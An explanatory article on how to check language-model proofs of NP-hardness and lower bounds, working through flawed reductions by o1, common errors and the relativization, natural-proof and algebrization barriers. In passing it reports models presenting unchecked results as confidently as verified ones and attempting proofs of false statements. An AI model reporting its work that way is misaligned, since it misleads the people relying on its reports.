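# Checking whether language-model proofs of computational hardness are correct

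## What a hardness proof claims and what makes it correct

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. A hardness proof shows that no program can solve a problem within given limits on these resources, or that any program that did could also be used to solve many other problems that researchers believe are hard.

Language models now write hardness proofs, from undergraduate exercises to research theorems. On November 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a proof of a 1979 conjecture about the limits of addition and multiplication. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), an internal version of the company's Claude model found the proof, and the release included a version for Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically. Many other machine-written proofs come only as ordinary mathematical prose. Someone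 has to check these, and that requires knowing exactly what a hardness proof claims.

### Problems, polynomial time and NP

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input, and each possible input is an instance of the problem. One example is Independent Set, which is about graphs. A graph is a collection of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. An instance of Independent Set consists of a graph and a number k, and the question is whether the graph contains k vertices with no edge between any two. Mount (2025), in *NP-Completeness*, illustrates the problem with a party whose host wants to invite as many friends as possible, but no two who dislike each other.

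An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some constant c, it takes at most on the order of n^c steps on every input of length n. The constant c can be very large, but the definition still excludes brute-force methods such as trying every subset of n vertices, which takes about 2^n steps. The class P contains the decision problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. The class NP contains the decision problems whose yes-answers have a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For Independent Set, the certificate is the list of k vertices.

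A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently published the first NP-completeness theorem, for a problem about logical satisfiability. Whether P and NP are the same class remains open, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* listed the question as unsolved on November 28, 2026. An NP-hardness proof therefore establishes only that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

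### Why hardness passes from A to B

A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient mapping that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. (There is a looser kind, which may call a solver for B many times. Every reduction in the textbook chapter by Erickson, *NP-Hardness*, fits the stricter form.)

If B had a fast algorithm, we could solve A on an input x by applying the mapping, running the algorithm for B on the result, and returning its answer. *Polynomial-time reductions* (Barak, 2019) bounds the running time of this procedure. If the mapping takes q(n) steps on inputs of length n, its output has length at most q(n), because a program cannot write more symbols than it takes steps. If the algorithm for B takes p(m) steps on inputs of length m, the whole procedure takes at most q(n) + p(q(n)) steps, which is polynomial when p and q are. A fast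 algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too.

Reducing B to a known hard problem does not show that B is hard. It only gives a way to solve B with a solver for the hard problem, which OpenDSA's online textbook page *NP-Completeness Proofs* calls a "(known) hard way" to solve it. Easy problems have such reductions too, since Cook's theorem gives a reduction to satisfiability from every problem in NP, including all those in P. People use "reduce from" and "reduce to" inconsistently, so it is better to judge the direction by which problem's instances go into the mapping and which come out.

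### From 3-SAT to Independent Set

The usual source of hardness is 3-SAT. Its instances are logical formulas over variables that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is three literals joined by "or", and the formula joins its clauses by "and". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true. Zhang, Hartline and Dimoulas (2022), in *Karp*, a paper on a programming language for reductions, use this example, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

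(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄)

The construction makes one vertex for each literal in each clause, six in all, and joins the three vertices of each clause into a triangle. It then joins any two vertices whose literals contradict each other, so x₁ in the left triangle is joined to ¬x₁ in the right, and ¬x₂ in the left to x₂ in the right. It sets k to the number of clauses, here 2. The triangles and the edges between them are called gadgets, small fixed pieces that each encode one clause or one constraint.

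The forward direction starts from a satisfying assignment, say one that makes x₁ and x₄ true. Each clause then has a true literal, and we pick x₁ from the left clause and x₄ from the right. Their vertices lie in different triangles, and the literals cannot contradict each other because the same assignment makes both true. Hence no edge joins the two vertices, and the graph has an independent set of size 2.

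The backward direction starts from any two vertices with no edge between them. Each triangle can contain at most one of them, so each contains exactly one. Their literals do not contradict each other, so one assignment can make both true, which gives each clause a true literal. For example, if the vertices are ¬x₂ on the left and ¬x₁ on the right, the assignment sets x₁ and x₂ to false and gives x₃ and x₄ any values. The argument has to cover all seven independent sets of size 2, including any that the designer did not have in mind. It also depends on the triangle edges. Without them, x₁ and x₃ from the first clause would count as an independent set, and the second clause could stay false.

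Both arguments work unchanged for a formula with any number of clauses. Mount also stresses that the construction treats all literals alike. It must not depend on which of them are true or on whether the formula is satisfiable.

### The proof obligations

The example contains everything that a proof of NP-hardness by reduction has to establish:

1. The source problem A is NP-hard, in exactly the version that the construction takes as input. 3-SAT qualifies. The version with two literals per clause does not help, because it has a polynomial-time algorithm.
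2. The mapping goes from A to B, where B is the problem whose hardness is at issue.
3. The construction produces an instance of B for every instance of A. If it works only for formulas in which each variable occurs both plain and negated, the author must deal with the other formulas separately.
4. Forward direction: a yes-instance of A gives a yes-instance of B.
5. Backward direction: if the resulting instance of B is a yes-instance, the instance of A was one too.
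6. The construction runs in polynomial time, and so has output of polynomial size. For Independent Set, m clauses give 3m vertices and fewer than 9m²/2 edges.

The forward argument must handle every instance of A, while the backward argument must handle every possible solution to only those instances of B that the construction can produce. Erickson tells students that the backward argument usually causes the most trouble. Barak calls the forward direction completeness and the backward direction soundness, and describes soundness as the main work in more advanced reductions. Only the construction has to be fast, because the translations between solutions are part of the proof and nobody needs to run them.

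Authors often skip the sixth obligation, which concerns running time. *The Karp Dataset* (DiCicco, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 90 written-out reductions for training and testing language models, omits running time from all its proofs because showing it is easy but tedious. This is defensible for well-known reductions but not in general, because a construction with unlimited time could solve the instance of A by brute force and then output a fixed yes-instance or no-instance of B to match. Both directions of the proof would then hold even if B were trivial.

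Membership in NP is proved separately from hardness. Mount proves it for Independent Set before giving the reduction, by describing a verifier that checks that k given vertices are distinct and that no edge joins any two of them. A write-up without this step can still correctly prove NP-hardness, but it is incomplete if the theorem claims NP-completeness.

### Lower bounds and their assumptions

To show that a problem has a fast algorithm, one good algorithm is enough. A lower bound is a claim about all of them: every algorithm or circuit of a stated kind needs at least a stated amount of a resource. The theorem from November 2026 is an example. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which one gets by picking one number from each row without reusing a column, multiplying the picks, and adding up the products over every way of picking. The theorem is that no small circuits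 built from additions and multiplications compute the permanent, where "small" means that the number of operations grows only polynomially with the table. A proof has to rule out every such circuit, including designs that no one has thought of. (For claimed proofs that P differs from NP, Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, accordingly looks for whether the argument takes account of all known techniques for fast algorithms.)

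The words "of a stated kind" matter just as much. As Naru News explains, the theorem about the permanent leaves P versus NP open because an ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, which gives it far more room for shortcuts than a circuit of additions and multiplications has.

A conditional lower bound depends on a named, unproved assumption. In the most familiar case, NP-hardness, the assumption is that P differs from NP. Other results need a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The proof must derive the bound from the assumption named in the theorem, because a proof that relies on a stronger assumption establishes a weaker theorem.

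### What a grader might be judging

A proof sketch conveys why a result should hold but leaves the reader to fill in some steps that a full proof would include. Barak gives both for another reduction from 3-SAT. The sketch is a paragraph on how to turn a clause into an equation, and the proof gives the full algorithm, its running time, and both directions of the equivalence. In practice, how much a proof may leave out depends on the audience. Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) designed the automatic grader for *TCS-Bench*, a benchmark of theorems from theoretical computer science, to allow remarks like "the rest follows by simple algebra" but reject critical gaps. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers general university mathematics rather than hardness proofs, used a rubric that allows implicit steps if a specialist would find them trivial.

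A grader, whether a person, a model or a program, could judge any of four things: whether the theorem is true, whether the construction preserves the answer, whether the argument shows that it does, and whether the write-up is complete. A single answer can get different verdicts on these. DiCicco and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model, also known as Strawberry, to reduce Independent Set to Induced Matching. An induced matching is a set of edges with no shared endpoints and no other edges between them. The model replaced each vertex with a pair of joined vertices. For each original edge, it then joined both vertices in one endpoint's pair to both vertices in the other's.

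The theorem is true and was already in the literature, and the construction works. But in the backward argument, the model collected only those vertices v whose own pair formed an edge of the matching, and a matching may consist entirely of edges between different pairs. For a graph of two joined vertices and k = 1, the matching can be one such crossing edge, and the model's "independent set of size 1" is then empty. A short repair is to replace each crossing edge with the edge inside one of the two pairs it touches. The write-up filled in every part of the prompt's template, which had no place for running time. The human expert gave the write-up 1 point out of 2.

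A grader can't infer that a proof is correct from the truth of its theorem, because a true statement can have any number of bad proofs. Zhang and colleagues found that a reduction from 3-SAT in a prominent online textbook was wrong, and gave an unsatisfiable formula that it maps to a yes-instance. The theorem it was meant to prove is still true. Woeginger's *The P-versus-NP page* lists dozens of attempts to settle whether P equals NP. Some conclude that P = NP and others that P ≠ NP. One of those conclusions must be right, so every failed attempt that reached it is a bad argument for a true statement.

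Answer-matching, the standard way to score models on mathematics with numerical answers, fails here because the task already states the theorem, so every response ends with the correct conclusion. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares strong published scores on final-answer mathematics with results on 398 theorems from 2026 computer science papers. The best of ten model configurations produced an accepted proof for 23.6% of these theorems in five runs. The two sets of problems also differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure the effect of answer-matching alone, but it does show that a high score on one kind of problem implies little about the score on the other. A model's willingness to write a proof is also not evidence that the statement is true. Paparas and colleagues cite BrokenMath, a benchmark of plausible but false statements from general mathematics, on which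 frontier models attempted a proof 29–70% of the time.

A grader can make a false acceptance, by passing a wrong proof, or a false rejection, by failing a correct one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that fail. A single accuracy figure can mislead because it combines the two kinds of error. Suppose a grader judges 50 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones and makes ten errors, so its accuracy is 90%. If all ten errors are false acceptances, its false acceptance rate is 20% and its false rejection rate is zero. If all ten are false rejections, the rates are reversed. Both rates also depend on what the grader is supposed to judge. Passing Strawberry's answer is correct if the grader is judging whether the construction works, but it is a false acceptance if the grader is judging whether the argument works.

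## How a wrong reduction can look right

It is easy to accept a wrong reduction because a write-up can look like a proof without being one. A write-up has plausible structure if, like a textbook reduction, it defines a mapping, uses a familiar gadget, gives each direction its own labelled paragraph, and ends each paragraph with the expected conclusion. It has a valid argument if every proof obligation follows from the definitions, for every instance and every solution. A reader can see the structure at a glance but has to check the argument line by line.

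When DiCicco and colleagues tested o1, their prompt supplied most of the answer's structure. Its template had a heading for the mapping, a heading for the proof of correctness, and a marked place for each direction of the proof. It also included the closing sentence of each direction, with "foo" and "bar" as placeholders for the two kinds of solution. An answer in this form therefore shows only that the model followed instructions.

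The paper prints two of o1's answers in full. Because o1 dates from 2024, these answers are weak evidence of what current models get wrong. But they are short enough to check completely, and they fail in different ways.

### Clique to Balanced Biclique: a false construction

The task was to prove that finding a large balanced biclique is NP-hard, by a reduction from Clique. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them. A bipartite graph has two sides, and its edges run only from one side to the other. A biclique is a set of vertices in a bipartite graph in which every vertex on the left has an edge to every vertex on the right. It is balanced if it has the same number of vertices on each side.

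Given a graph G and a number k, o1 put the vertices of G on the left and a copy v′ of each vertex v on the right. For each edge of G between u and v, the construction joins u to v′ and v to u′. This is meant to turn a clique of k vertices into a biclique, with those k vertices on the left and their copies on the right.

The backward argument starts from a biclique with k vertices on each side and proposes the left half as the clique. This works if the right half consists of copies of the vertices in the left half, which need not be true. In that case, for any two vertices u and v in the left half, the copy v′ is in the right half, so the biclique contains an edge from u to v′, and hence u and v are adjacent in G.

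DiCicco and colleagues give the counterexample K₃,₃. This graph has three vertices a₁, a₂, a₃, three vertices b₁, b₂, b₃, and an edge from every a to every b. It contains no triangle, so for k = 3 the answer to Clique is no. But in the constructed graph, a₁, a₂, a₃ on the left and b₁′, b₂′, b₃′ on the right form a balanced biclique with three vertices per side, so the construction turns a no-instance into a yes-instance. DiCicco and colleagues call this a well-known naive reduction that is "somewhat convincing, but completely incorrect", and they gave it no points.

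Their comment ends there, but working through a smaller graph by hand reveals a second flaw, in the forward direction. No vertex of G has an edge to itself, so the construction never joins a vertex to its own copy. Let k = 2 and let G be a single edge between a and b, so that a and b form a clique of size 2. The constructed graph has only the edges a–b′ and b–a′, but a biclique with two vertices per side would also need a–a′ and b–b′, so the construction turns a yes-instance into a no-instance. The forward argument in o1's answer looks right because it is stated for "every pair" u, v in the clique. Its claim is true when u and v are different vertices, but the conclusion also needs the case where they are the same.

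This example counts k vertices per side, as o1's proof does. The construction is less clear, since it sets the required size to k, but the proof later discusses bicliques with 2k vertices in total. If the required size counts all vertices, the single edge is not a counterexample, because a and b′ alone form a balanced biclique of size 2. A triangle with k = 3 is a counterexample to the forward direction under either count, because the graph constructed from it is a ring of six vertices, where a balanced biclique has at most one vertex per side.

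Joining every vertex to its own copy would repair the forward direction, but K₃,₃ would still be a counterexample to the backward direction. Better writing would not fix the proof, because the equivalence o1 tried to prove is false.

### Independent Set to Induced Matching: a gap in the proof

The other answer has the opposite problem. Its construction replaces each vertex of G with a pair of vertices joined by an edge, and adds all four edges between two pairs when their original vertices are adjacent. In the backward argument, M is an induced matching of size k, and S is the set of vertices of G whose pairs are edges of M.

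The answer then correctly shows, in four bullet points, that no two vertices in S are adjacent. It concludes that S is an independent set of size k, but it never shows that S has k vertices. If M consists only of crossing edges, S is empty. The four bullet points are still true, because an empty set has no adjacent vertices, but the conclusion is false.

There is a repair that does not even need to swap the crossing edges for edges inside pairs. Call v the base vertex of both vertices in its pair. From each edge of M, choose either endpoint and take its base vertex. Now consider the chosen endpoints p and q of two different edges of M:

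- If p and q had the same base vertex, they would be the two members of one pair, and the construction joins those.
- If their base vertices were adjacent in G, the construction would have joined p to q as well.

In both cases an edge would connect two different edges of M, which an induced matching does not allow. So the k edges of M yield k different base vertices, no two adjacent. This argument covers every induced matching, whether or not its edges cross between pairs.

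The construction is correct and small. It preserves the answer on every graph, and it turns a graph with n vertices and m edges into one with 2n vertices and n + 4m edges. DiCicco and colleagues note that it is more compact than a well-known reduction Cameron published in 1989, which uses long paths where o1 used single edges.

If the only choices are pass and fail, the argument deserves a fail, even if the repair takes a few lines and any specialist would find it. The point of the backward direction is to show that the set is large enough. Every graph has an independent set of size zero, so showing only that S is independent establishes nothing about the instance. The expert's single mark of 1 out of 2 is a fair compromise, but it doesn't show that the construction is reliable and that half of its proof should be rewritten. With separate marks, this answer would pass on the construction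 and fail on the argument, while the biclique answer would fail on both.

### Intended solutions and all solutions

Both backward arguments fail because they consider only the kind of solution that the forward direction produces (bicliques whose right half copies the left, and matchings made of edges inside pairs). Lecture notes from UT Dallas describe the backward step as a procedure that turns an arbitrary certificate for the new instance into a certificate for the old one. The designer of a gadget can easily forget that the certificate is arbitrary, because they have the intended solution in mind while writing the proof.

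It can get lost even in a formula. Janičić (2025), in *A SAT-based Approach for Specification, Analysis, and Justification of Reductions*, states the backward direction correctly: if the constructed instance has any certificate, then the original instance has one too. He adds that concrete proofs often work with a translation of certificates instead. If R(x) is the constructed instance and R(c) the translation of a possible certificate c, such proofs show that

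c is a certificate for x ⇔ R(c) is a certificate for R(x), for every c.

This is enough in his own example, a reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one endpoint of every edge, and the translation maps a set of vertices to its complement, the vertices not in the set. Every set is the complement of some set, so the translation can produce every possible vertex cover.

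In general the formula is weaker than the backward direction, because it does not cover certificates that are not translations of anything. For example, suppose we add the missing edges between each vertex and its copy in the biclique construction, and translate a set C into C on the left together with its copies on the right. Then, for every graph and every C, C is a clique exactly when its translation is a biclique. This equivalence is easy to prove, and the proof has two labelled directions, but the reduction is still wrong because the biclique found in K₃,₃ is not the translation of any set.

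AI coding agents made a similar error in *Problem Reductions at Scale* (Pan, An and Liu, 2026), which used them to build a software library of 265 reductions among 190 problems. Each reduction includes code that converts solutions of the new instance back into solutions of the old one. The unit tests tried this backward code only on the one solution that a brute-force solver returned. Later testing found four reductions whose backward code worked on that solution but produced invalid results when a different solver returned another valid one. As with Induced Matching, the construction can be correct even if the backward code is faulty. The later testing may also have missed other errors, so the four it found don't give an error rate for the library.

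Pan and colleagues observe that when agents make up their own examples, they tend to produce toy cases that meet the formal requirements but lack the structure that makes the reduction difficult. This helps explain the errors. A single edge can expose the gap in o1's matching proof, but only if one also thinks of the crossing solution.

### Other common errors

Janičić lists three pitfalls in NP-completeness proofs: reducing in the wrong direction, proving only one direction of the equivalence, and forgetting to show that the problem is in NP. All three occur in published papers as well as student work. Some of the errors below leave a proof in which every sentence is true.

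A reduction can look right even when it goes in the wrong direction. In an exercise on a slide from a Boston University course (2021), students must prove that 3-SAT is hard by a reduction from SAT, the version of the problem without a limit on clause length. An imaginary classmate proposes to take a 3-SAT formula and output it unchanged, since it is already a SAT formula. This mapping is fast and preserves the answer, but it reduces 3-SAT to SAT. It therefore shows that SAT is at least as hard as 3-SAT, while the exercise asks for the reverse. The error is obvious when the mapping takes one line but much less so when it takes a page, particularly if the proof opens by stating the correct direction.

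Proving only one direction of the equivalence gives no evidence that B is hard, because a trivial mapping can satisfy either direction alone. A mapping that always outputs the same yes-instance of B satisfies the forward direction for every problem A, since every yes-instance of A maps to a yes-instance of B. A mapping that always outputs a no-instance satisfies the backward direction, since nothing maps to a yes-instance of B.

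When a reduction produces exponentially large output, the cause is usually that its input numbers are written in binary. Subset Sum asks whether some of the given whole numbers add up to a target t. Suppose a reduction from Subset Sum to a graph problem represents each number a by a path of a vertices. A number with 100 binary digits takes up 100 symbols in the input, but its path has at least 2⁹⁹ vertices. Both directions of the proof can still be correct, and the construction runs quickly on small numbers.

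Restricting the reduction to small numbers does not fix it, because Subset Sum is easy when the target sum t is small. An algorithm that keeps a table of reachable sums solves Subset Sum for n numbers in about n × t steps. The usual remedy is to reduce from a problem that remains NP-hard even when the numbers are small, such as 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether given numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums.

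The small-number version of Subset Sum is an easy special case of a hard problem. Clique with a fixed k is another, since it has a polynomial-time algorithm, as Janičić mentions in a footnote. For k = 3, the algorithm can try all triples of vertices, of which there are fewer than n³. A reduction from Clique that works only for k = 3 therefore does not prove hardness, and a proof may introduce this restriction with a harmless-looking phrase such as "for simplicity, let k = 3". The size of the construction can also limit a reduction to fixed k. Making one new vertex for every set of k old ones is polynomial for each fixed k, but not when k is part of the input, as it is in the hard version of Clique.

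A proof can also change the definition of a problem partway through. If a proof about Induced Matching shows only that the chosen edges share no endpoints, it has switched to ordinary Matching, which can be solved in polynomial time. The biclique answer has a milder version of this fault, since it gives the size as k in the construction and 2k in the proof.

Human authors also write proofs in which the construction falls slightly short of the definition. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. Its definition required a consistency property to hold perfectly, but its construction guaranteed the property only statistically, with a tiny chance of failure. Early human reviewers missed the mismatch, and Google's Gemini model found it. The preprint was not an NP-hardness proof, but a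 reduction can fail in the same way if the definition requires a property to hold always and the gadget guarantees it only with high probability.

The last common error is an unproved claim about a gadget. For example, the faulty textbook reduction that Zhang and colleagues found maps 3-SAT to Directed Hamiltonian Cycle, which asks whether a route along one-way edges can visit every vertex exactly once and return to its start. The constructed graph has rows of vertices, with triangles attached that lead to the clauses. The direction of the triangles is supposed to control how a route moves along and between the rows. Zhang and colleagues' counterexample is an unsatisfiable formula with 3 variables and 8 clauses whose graph nevertheless has a Hamiltonian cycle. Roughly, the textbook left out extra vertices between neighbouring triangles, and without them the cycle can move in ways the designer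 did not intend. Someone who knows the correct version could easily miss this, because the picture contains all the familiar parts. A reader can check for this error by looking for a statement of what every possible cycle must do inside the gadget, and a reason for it.

### What is known about current models

Few reports describe how the models of 2025 and 2026 fail at reductions. Pan and colleagues come closest. Their agents implemented human-selected reductions in code and wrote up a proof for each, but the defects the paper reports are in the software, not the proofs. The two 2026 benchmarks of research-level theory score each proof as a whole. On TCS-Bench, the best single model, GPT-5.6 Pro, succeeded on 68% of 300 tasks. Yang and colleagues break down their TCSAlgBench results by subject area. Neither set of results shows how often a model gets the direction of a reduction wrong or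 loses track of a solution.

The evaluation criteria that Paparas and colleagues include in their prompt are more informative. Under these criteria, the model must not add conditions such as k ≥ 2 or the assumption that a set is non-empty, apply a property to objects that don't have it, or skip boundary cases. o1's matching proof failed because of an empty set. However, the criteria don't show how often each error occurs.

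Language models also write correct reductions. Woodruff and colleagues include one by Gemini that proves NP-hardness by reducing from Subset Sum. Across their wider set of case studies, they also saw failures, including dropped constraints, theorems applied where their conditions do not hold, and vague passages that hide gaps. The researchers were reporting successful collaborations, so their case studies cannot show how often a typical attempt fails.

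The rest of the evidence comes from other kinds of proof. In *Gödel Test* (2025), researchers gave GPT-5 five easy conjectures, and it got two wrong. Both wrong answers looked plausible, even convincing, until the researchers examined them in detail. In one, the model found the algorithm the researchers had in mind but could not analyse it correctly. Similarly, o1 found a working construction for Induced Matching but failed to prove that it worked.

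Two later works describe habits that would produce this pattern. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for proving open problems in mathematics, reports that language models give excessive detail on routine steps and then pass over the hard one with a phrase such as "it is straightforward to verify". The matching proof fits this description well, with four bullet points on independence and none on size. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls one category of failure "premise smuggling", a term that suits the biclique proof, which assumes without comment that the right half copies the left. The author tested the categories on only eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, already an old model at the time, so the paper is more useful for its vocabulary than for its statistics.

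Padhi (2026) solved the five problems in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* over two months with Anthropic's Claude, which produced the ideas, the proofs and the code. Padhi, whose only mathematical training was one university calculus course, writes that a subtly wrong reduction "looks exactly like one that is right". He uses "reduction" to mean rewriting one counting problem as another, but reductions in hardness proofs present the same difficulty. Claude's tone did not help him either, because it reported a pattern confirmed on five values as confidently as an identity it had verified symbolically.

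Experienced reviewers and other models can miss such errors too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) covers eleven mathematical preprints that OpenAI released, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify, an automated checking system, found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. Twelve independent rounds of checking by recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI also found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft and suggested a fix for each.

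## How a wrong lower bound can look right

Someone who doubts a reduction can run it on a small graph and compare the answers, but they can't test a lower bound this way because it is a claim about every algorithm of a stated kind. Timing a thousand algorithms shows only that those thousand are slow. Tests on small inputs also provide little evidence, because most lower bounds describe how the required time or other resources grow as inputs get longer without limit.

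Test runs can even support a lower bound that is false. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a widely believed lower bound for 3-SAT by publishing a faster algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best proved running time does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to avoid that search. Anyone who had tested the algorithm would have seen an exhaustive search and counted it as support for the lower bound.

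That leaves the argument itself. Wrong arguments for lower bounds tend to share one flaw, an assumption, usually unstated, about how the algorithm works.

### Comparing every pair

Suppose we have n numbers and want to know whether any two are equal. An algorithm may compare two numbers at a time, and each comparison reveals which is larger or that they are equal. Here is an argument that it needs n(n−1)/2 comparisons:

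> There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and any of them could be the only duplicate. If the algorithm never compares some pair, those two numbers might be equal and it would miss the duplicate. So it must compare every pair.

Sorting the numbers first disproves this bound. Merge sort, a standard method, puts 1,000 numbers in order with fewer than 9,000 comparisons. Any duplicates are then next to each other, and 999 more comparisons find them. The total is under 10,000, far below the supposed minimum of 499,500.

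The faulty step is the second sentence. Once an algorithm has found that 3 < 5 and 5 < 8, it doesn't need to compare 3 with 8. To make it miss a duplicate, we would have to change the 3 to an 8, but that would change the result of the earlier comparison with 5. The argument assumes that the algorithm checks pairs one by one and never combines the results, which is how most people would first program the task.

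The same argument is correct if a comparison shows only whether two numbers are equal. When all n numbers are different, every comparison returns "not equal", and making one uncompared pair equal changes none of those answers. A grader therefore can't judge the argument without reading the definition of a comparison.

The following argument gives a correct lower bound when comparisons reveal order. Given n different numbers, the algorithm must directly compare every pair of neighbours in sorted order. Otherwise, we could change one neighbour to equal the other without changing the result of any comparison. The results therefore determine the whole order. There are n! possible orders, and each comparison of different numbers has two outcomes, so some order requires at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For 1,000 numbers, that is 8,530. The bound holds however the algorithm chooses its comparisons.

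Even this is a bound on comparisons only. A program can instead find duplicates in roughly n steps on average by using a hash table, which computes a storage place from each number's value.

### Arguments that prove too much

The argument about pairs is easy to dismiss because sorting is familiar. For a problem like 3-SAT, nobody has a fast algorithm to offer as a counterexample, but some similar problems do have fast algorithms. A checker can substitute one of these easy problems for the hard one and see whether every step still holds. If it does, the argument would also prove that the easy problem is hard, so it must contain an error, even if nobody has found it.

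A large number of possible solutions doesn't prove that a problem is hard. One faulty argument for the hardness of 3-SAT is that a formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, any one of which might be the only one that works, so an algorithm has to try them all. The same reasoning would apply to linear equations modulo 2, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, where only the remainder after division by 2 counts. These also have 2^n possible assignments, of which exactly one might work. But the elimination method from school algebra solves n such equations in about n³ steps by adding equations together to get new ones, each of which can rule out half of all assignments at once. 2-SAT, which has two literals per clause, also has 2^n assignments and a fast algorithm.

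The easy relative of the permanent is the determinant, which is the same sum of products except that half of them carry a minus sign. Both sums have n! products, but elimination computes the determinant in about n³ operations, so counting products can't show that the permanent takes about n! operations. A proof that the permanent is hard, such as the November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, must contain a step that fails for the determinant because of the minus signs.

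Aaronson puts this test first on his list of signs that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP is wrong. He expects an author to be able to explain immediately why the proof fails for 2-SAT and for linear equations modulo 2. This is also a good question for a grader to ask a language model, though a fluent answer needs checking like any other step. Passing the test doesn't show that a proof is correct, because an argument that fails on every easy relative may still be wrong for some other reason. If an argument is too vague, it may be impossible to rerun on another problem at all.

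### Deolalikar's manuscript

The best-known use of the test came in August 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a manuscript of about 100 pages claiming to prove P ≠ NP. It was a serious attempt that drew on logic and statistical physics. Prominent mathematicians and computer scientists examined it in public, mostly in the comments on theorist Richard Lipton's blog.

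Deolalikar relied on a known fact about random satisfiability formulas. When such a formula has almost as many clauses as it can have and still be satisfiable, its satisfying assignments form many clusters that lie far apart, and within each cluster many variables are frozen at one value. Researchers had established this for clauses somewhat longer than three literals. Deolalikar argued that a polynomial-time algorithm could handle only solution sets that have a simple description, and that the solution sets of these formulas do not have one.

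The commenters applied the argument to random systems of linear equations modulo 2. The solutions to these systems also form distant clusters with frozen variables, but Gaussian elimination finds them quickly. Clustering alone therefore does not make a problem hard, and the manuscript did not convincingly explain which step of its argument would fail for linear equations.

A related objection applies to any satisfiable formula, not only random ones. Given one of the formula's satisfying assignments, we can swap every variable that the assignment makes true with its negation. The solution set keeps the same shape, but setting all variables to false is now a solution. Deciding satisfiability is therefore trivial for formulas changed this way, however complicated their solution sets look.

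Within about a week, experts had also found specific faults. Neil Immerman, who helped prove the theorem that characterises polynomial time in terms of logic, pointed out that the manuscript applied it to a restricted logic that captures only some polynomial-time algorithms. Deolalikar's mistake was a far more sophisticated version of the one in the argument about pairs, since his proof covered only algorithms that work in a certain way. The test on linear equations was useful because it showed that some such fault had to exist.

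### Relativization, natural proofs and algebrization

Complexity theorists have also proved that families of methods cannot settle P versus NP. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) lists the three barriers: relativization (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975), natural proofs (Razborov and Rudich, 1994) and algebrization (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008). Each can serve as a screening test for a claimed proof.

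Relativization tests a proof using an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question about one fixed problem in a single step. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ. To screen a claimed proof of P ≠ NP, we give every algorithm in it access to the first oracle. If each step remains true, the proof would also show that P and NP differ in a setting where they are equal, so it is wrong. This test catches arguments that treat algorithms as black boxes, running them and contradicting their outputs without examining how they work.

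The natural proofs barrier applies to circuit lower bounds, many of which identify a property that the hard function has and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if a program can test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of values, and if a random function has the property with a probability that is not too small. Such a property would distinguish random functions from all functions with small circuits. But cryptographers believe that there are pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits and which no efficient test can tell from random ones. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

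The algebrization barrier applies to algebraic proof techniques that avoid the relativization barrier. Around 1990, researchers proved important theorems by turning logical formulas into polynomials and evaluating them at numbers other than 0 and 1, a technique that does not relativize. Aaronson and Wigderson gave algorithms access to a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on zeros and ones. They showed that these theorems carry over to this setting, and that techniques which carry over cannot settle P versus NP.

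A barrier rules out a method only for a particular kind of goal, so a grader who rejected every relativizing or natural argument would reject some correct proofs. The proof that more time lets algorithms solve more problems relativizes, and there is a correct natural proof that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot compute whether the number of ones in the input is odd. The barriers also don't help check an ordinary NP-hardness reduction, which doesn't try to separate P from NP. A proof that avoids all three barriers may still contain a simple mistake.

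Deciding whether a proof meets a barrier also takes judgment. Maier describes a public project, begun on November 22, 2026, in which AI agents work on P versus NP and every lemma must pass the proof checker Lean. At a separate "barrier desk", an agent assesses each new approach against the three barriers, but Lean does not check its rulings. After about twenty hours the project had 457 checked lemmas, but no checked result had met any of its milestones. To show how far away the goal is, Maier notes that for general circuits, the best lower bounds for explicit functions are only slightly above three gates per input.

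### GPT-4's argument for P ≠ NP

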